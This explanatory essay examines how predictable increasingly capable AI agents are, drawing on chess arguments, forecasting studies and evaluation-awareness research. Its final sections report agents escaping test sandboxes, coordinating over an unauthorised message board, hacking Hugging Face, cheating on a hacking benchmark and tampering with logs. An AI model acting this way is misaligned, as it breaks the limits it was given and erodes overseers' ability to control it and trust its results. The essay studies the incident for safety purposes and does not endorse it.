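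Their best reply is that a forecaster doesn't need a record of the same contest if the difference in ability is large enough. For example, people could predict that an army with machine guns would beat one with spears without having seen those two armies fight before. The weaker side's advantage in resources may not last either, since a more capable side can acquire resources, and the specialised versions of Leela won many games that an ordinary engine would probably have lost. The chess comparison can't show how large the difference in ability would be.

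### Does unpredictability make safety impossible?

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though he thinks people can make AI safer because they can predict some of what it will do. His proof doesn't establish that completely safe AI is impossible, because an agent is unsafe only if it can take harmful actions and nobody can rule them out. Someone who can't predict a chess engine's moves still knows that none of them will take money from a bank account.

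Yampolskiy could answer that outside a board game nobody can list all the harmful actions, so nobody can remove them all. That is a strong argument against a complete guarantee of safety, but bridges and medicines don't come with one either, and his conclusion doesn't indicate how large the remaining risk would be.

To predict an agent's decision, an observer needs only the part of the agent's model of the world that affects that decision. A meteorologist understands the weather far better than her neighbour does, but the neighbour can still predict that she will take an umbrella when it is pouring. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* therefore asks too much of the observer when it argues that predicting an agent requires capturing its model of the world, and that an observer must fail with a more intelligent agent because that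 agent's model is better.

The essay's argument about goals is stronger. Developers may give an agent a goal that only roughly matches what they want, as when a school is told to raise exam results. The school may begin by teaching better, which everyone wanted, but under enough pressure it may drop every subject without an exam. A more capable agent is more likely to push a goal to the point where it does harm, so its developers need to know the goal more accurately. The essay cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that under certain assumptions the harm can grow without limit.

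One reply is to build agents that let people correct them, so that developers don't have to get the goal right the first time. According to the essay, developers would still have to predict the agent's goal, but several times instead of once. This is true, but they can learn from the early attempts, provided that no early mistake is disastrous and the agent continues to accept correction.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that the necessary predictions may be impossible. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought it through. If a simple method could predict whether a highly intelligent system would act safely, the system could apply it to itself and know the answer in advance. They conclude that no such method exists.

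They admit that they can't derive their assumption from first principles, and it seems too strong for the conclusion. People often don't know what they will decide about a job offer but are sure that they won't poison the employer. A prediction about safety may need only knowledge of what a system won't do. The argument also covers only methods simpler than the system itself, so it doesn't exclude running a copy in a test environment. The argument's best defence is that a highly intelligent system might discover a reason for a harmful action that neither it nor anyone else had considered, and a test would catch this only if the same reason came up during the test.

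### Does superiority at chess carry over to the world?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a 2022 essay that AI would change the world but would not take it over by planning better than people, which is how it beats them at chess. Looking further ahead helps in chess because the rules never change and nothing happens by chance. In business or politics, uncertainty grows with every month of a plan, so better calculation helps less and less. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage in short tasks with clear feedback. They think people could use such AI as a tool to compete successfully with a system that has long-term plans.

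An agent that can correct its course may not need to predict far ahead, as with the robust plans that work despite chaos. For example, a general who wins each week's battle doesn't need a forecast for the whole war. Barak and Edelman could reply that the other side also corrects its course, using its own AI tools. But those tools would have to be nearly as good as the opposing system at each short task, and people would have to act on their advice quickly enough.

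In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that chess is typical. They think there are few real tasks in which human limitations are serious enough for AI to far outperform people. For example, they believe that much of the error in forecasting political events is unavoidable and that trained people are already close to the best achievable accuracy. They also distinguish ability from power, because a system can do only what people and institutions allow.

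Their comparison is with people who have tools and work in teams, which is fairer than testing a machine against one unaided person. But the share of a forecaster's error that is unavoidable depends on what the forecaster can measure, as Thorp and Shannon's roulette computer showed. Small advantages also add up over many decisions, and a capable agent might persuade people to give it more power. The room for improvement may differ greatly between tasks. There is none in noughts and crosses, but there was a lot in chess, since Regan's ratings imply that Stockfish 16 would score about 0.99 points per game against a player rated 2800.

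Bostrom's scenario of a sudden rise to superintelligence requires an agent to become much better at predicting its surroundings by modifying itself. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses a model of an agent that updates its beliefs from evidence to argue that self-modification alone can improve prediction only to a limited extent. However well an agent reasons, if it can learn only from the results of tosses, it needs thousands of them to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time.

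An agent that can act in the world has other ways to learn. It could weigh the coin, film the toss or obtain the records of someone who had already tossed it. Bostrom expects most agents to seek information and resources, among other things, so Benthall's limit applies most clearly to an agent that can only think. For any other agent, an observer would also need to know what data and equipment it could get, and how soon.

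## How well can the actions of today's AI systems be forecast?

Developers can forecast roughly how often a new AI model will misbehave in familiar ways, as long as people use it much as they used the last one. They are worse at forecasting what it will do in a particular case. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, which OpenAI had not expected.

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents that write code or operate a computer. An observer might want to know how capable a model will be, how often it will behave a certain way, or what it will do in one case. For a chess engine, these would be its rating, the share of games in which it sacrifices its queen, and its next move.

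A language model usually picks each word at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so the same question can get different answers. An observer who knew all the probabilities would still sometimes guess wrong, as with a poker program's mixed strategy.

### How capable will a model be?

Language models improve fairly smoothly as they get bigger. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give the usual rule, in which N is the number of adjustable settings in the model and the loss measures how badly it predicts text:

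loss is proportional to N^(−α).

If α were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have a loss about 21% lower. That estimate is useful for planning a training run, but not for predicting which problems the larger model will solve.

Language models can forecast how training will go, but their results are uneven. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares 11 of them with simpler forecasting methods, using a skill score on which zero normally means no better than a simple reference forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.65 when forecasting fine-tuning, in which a finished model gets extra training on selected examples. When forecasting reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, the commercial models scored between −0.15 and 0.43 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, so a model's skill at forecasting one kind of training was a poor guide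 to its skill at forecasting the other.

### Which questions will it get right?

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, forecast success on single questions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that the work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The method has four steps:

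1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more, for how much it demands of such things as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science.
2. It also rates how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice questions give some of it away.
3. The researchers put the questions to the model they want to predict and record which ones it gets right.
4. They train a small program to turn the 19 ratings into a probability of success.

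A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. Suppose its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

Zhou and colleagues tested forecasts of whether a model would answer a question correctly, using 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The score is the chance that the forecast probability of a correct answer was higher for a randomly chosen question the model got right than for a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

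| Model | Questions it got right | Forecast score, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Weighted average of all 15 | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. A language model trained to forecast success directly from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks, but its average fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks.

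Babbage-002, by far the weakest model, was harder to predict than GPT-4o in every column, so the drop for o1 may not mean that more intelligent models are harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty at both extremes to their questions, too few of which were hard enough for the best models or easy enough for the worst. All 15 models are now old, and even fewer of the questions would be difficult for current ones.

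These forecasts resemble the outcome claim on a small scale. Someone can be sure that o1 will solve a maths problem without knowing the answer, just as a beginner can be sure that an engine will find the winning move without knowing what it is. The forecaster is also far weaker than the agent, because it is a small program that trains in four seconds on a laptop processor, although it relies on a language model for the ratings.

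### How often will it misbehave?

A test can miss rare behaviour that later appears in use. If each conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 1% chance of finding one. Over 100,000 conversations, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a small test by measuring how likely each query is to produce the bad answer, even if it never does so in the test. They then look at the most dangerous queries. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst query one would expect among n, they find that approximately

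−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten worst queries in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The negative base-10 logarithm of that chance has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and should fall by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

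To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the worst query were that close 72% of the time. Their average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by much more. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

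Jones and colleagues also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by only 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. They acknowledge that a model's quiz answers may not show what it would do with real power.

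The forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale and assume that queries in actual use are the same kind as those in the test. Attackers who learn from their failed attempts would break this assumption. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate the individual probabilities more accurately. This could improve the inputs to the forecasts, but they would still depend on the same assumption.

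OpenAI has tried to make the test more like actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), it had a new model, GPT-5.4, write new replies in earlier ChatGPT conversations. It then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tools and producing disallowed sexual content, to forecast how often each would occur after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. OpenAI reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a test made of deliberately difficult prompts.

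In 8 of the 11 cases with large changes, the method had a smaller error than assuming that nothing would change. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would do better in at least 8 of the 11 cases about 23% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not decisive. Another language model counted the misbehaviour both before and after release, so anything it overlooks would be missing from both counts. Old conversations also can't show what people will try once they have a more capable model.

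### Are a model's mistakes systematic or erratic?

If the right answer to a question is A, a model that always answers C is wrong but easy to predict. One that wavers between B, C and D is just as wrong and much harder to predict. Hägele and colleagues separate the two kinds of error with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They usually ran each question at least 30 times, on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety.

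The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more and less reasoning than usual, variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make more erratic ones on the hardest questions, though this latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

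Larger models can behave less erratically overall even when variance makes up a larger share of their error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a large one has 0.04 and 0.06. The share of error due to variance rises from 25% to 60%, but the variance itself falls by 40%. An observer who expects the right answer would predict the large model much better.

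*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the tasks in the study had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe training had rewarded roughly what the developers wanted on them. They warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve.

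*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests that more capable models can be easier to predict. The researchers inferred a model's underlying belief from some of its answers and used it to predict the others, including decisions in new subject areas. This worked much better for more capable models because they behaved more consistently across settings. An observer who knows what such a model believes may need little else to predict its choices, at least in similar settings.

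### Can a model predict itself?

A person can sometimes predict their own decisions better than anyone else, and researchers have asked whether language models have a similar advantage. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about what it would say, such as the second letter of its answer. They then trained another model on the same examples and compared how well the two predicted the first model's answers.

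| Model predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Although GPT-4o was the more capable model, it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself, and more training examples raised its score only to 35.2%. A grandmaster likewise can't reliably guess a beginner's moves. Llama predicted GPT-4o somewhat better than GPT-4o had predicted itself before the special training, when GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. A weaker model with the right data can therefore learn something about a stronger one, although Llama was still wrong on most questions.

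Binder and colleagues suggested that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the second letter. That would explain why the models failed at questions about longer answers, such as the mood of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The researchers also point out that one could run the model to see what it does, instead of asking it to predict itself.

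Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is real:

- *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict similar models better in general. A model is most similar to itself, and they found no further advantage.
- In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
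- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from different models did, even when those models were stronger.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that what models say about themselves is mostly generic and does not become more informative in more capable models.
- In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines, a simple statistical method that saw only the input did as well as the model's own report.

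The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. Developers can't yet rely on asking a model what it will do.

Forecasters can also use evidence from weaker models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has forecasters estimate the probability that fine-tuning a model on a given set of data will make it misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. In one version of the test, forecasters also see what happened to strictly weaker models after training on the same data. People judging a new system from its predecessors are in much the same position. The evidence helps if misbehaviour changes gradually with ability, but it could mislead them about behaviour that only the stronger model can carry out.

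### When the model recognises the test

All these forecasts rely on a model behaving in use as it did in the test. A chess engine meets this condition because it runs the same search in rated and friendly games. Language models, however, can often detect that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark that measures this ability, and warn that test results lose their validity if models behave differently when they detect a test.

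*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects recent figures for Anthropic's Claude models. Internal activity suggesting that the model had recognised a test appeared in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned in about 9% of transcripts that it might be in a test.

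How much this distorts a forecast depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a programming agent takes a harmful shortcut in 2% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 26% of the test tasks, the measured rate will be about 1.5%, a modest error. But if it recognises exactly the tasks that offer a tempting shortcut, perhaps because they look like traps, the measured rate will be zero.

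Counting how often a model says it is being tested isn't enough to tell whether testing affects its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its tests but treats the count as a lower limit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, even if they never mention being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often recognises tests and doesn't always say so.

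There is less agreement about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. OpenAI writes that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. But the paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

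Training can make tests a less reliable guide to how a model will behave in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising tests. Replaying real conversations avoids part of this difficulty, since in OpenAI's study GPT-5.4 suspected a test about as often in the replays as in real use. A realistic test is much harder to build for an agent with access to a company's computers.

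### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. The models were running with reduced safeguards.

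OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 7 to 13 July.

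About 1,200 agents in separate environments communicated through an unauthorised message board. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the hacking test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that there were more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

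The agents' motive was hard to establish even afterwards. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later inferred that they had mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The two motives would lead to different forecasts, since an agent that only wants answers has no use for the scorer's code or logs once it has the answers. The investigators also had to allow for false evidence, because 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

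Some of this was foreseeable. OpenAI isolated the agents because it knew that hacking tests could be dangerous. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, published in May, had measured how often leading models exploit loopholes in their tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) also reports that the behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

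The scale of the attack was apparently much less expected. One of the investigators titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

With so many agents, behaviour that is unlikely in any one of them can be likely to occur in at least one. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of starting an unauthorised message board, there was a 70% chance that at least one would. Once the board existed, the agents were no longer independent, because one agent's idea could reach all the others. A forecast that treats every conversation as separate, as Jones and colleagues' does, would miss this.

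A good forecast for the group also would not have predicted what each agent would do. Someone who knew only that 700 of 1,200 agents would join could have been right about a randomly chosen agent at most 58% of the time. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes an agent that decided not to take part because it considered another agent's actions malicious.

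Hundreds of agents worked towards much the same end for days, so the attack doesn't fit the picture of advanced AI failing mainly through erratic mistakes. It better fits the warning by Hägele and colleagues about rewarding the wrong thing, because the test rewarded whatever the scorer accepted, which was not quite what OpenAI wanted.

### Was it superior ability that caused the surprise?

The chess-engine argument explains a failed prediction only if the observer was less capable than the agent. OpenAI could also have been surprised because it misjudged what the agents were trying to do, or because it trusted controls that did not work.

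There is strong evidence that containment was weak. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards the company uses for its public products would have detected the attack. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own safeguards, but if it is correct, OpenAI could have noticed the attack by running those safeguards, without predicting any step in it.

OpenAI also misjudged the agents' goal. CyberScoop reports that the company described the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. An observer who expected the agents to solve the hacking tasks as set had no reason to watch the scorer. If the observer had known that the agents were trying to satisfy the scorer by any available means, he or she could have expected attacks on it, though not the particular flaws the agents would use.

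Superior ability may explain why nobody foresaw those flaws. If OpenAI's staff could have named each one in advance, they could have fixed it, which is the copying argument applied to defence. But their failure to find the flaws doesn't show that they couldn't have found them. A thousand agents searching for days may find a flaw that a more skilled security expert missed in an afternoon.

A hacker who was as skilled as the agents but believed that the controls worked and that the agents would follow the rules would have been just as surprised as OpenAI. A less skilled observer who doubted both would have expected some kind of trouble. This suggests that the surprise came mostly from mistaken beliefs about the goal and the controls, and that the difference in ability mattered mainly for the details.

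However, whether controls can contain an agent depends partly on the agent's ability. The same environment might have easily contained an earlier model. As agents improve, developers will have to judge whether their controls are still strong enough, and they will learn little from how well those controls held weaker agents.
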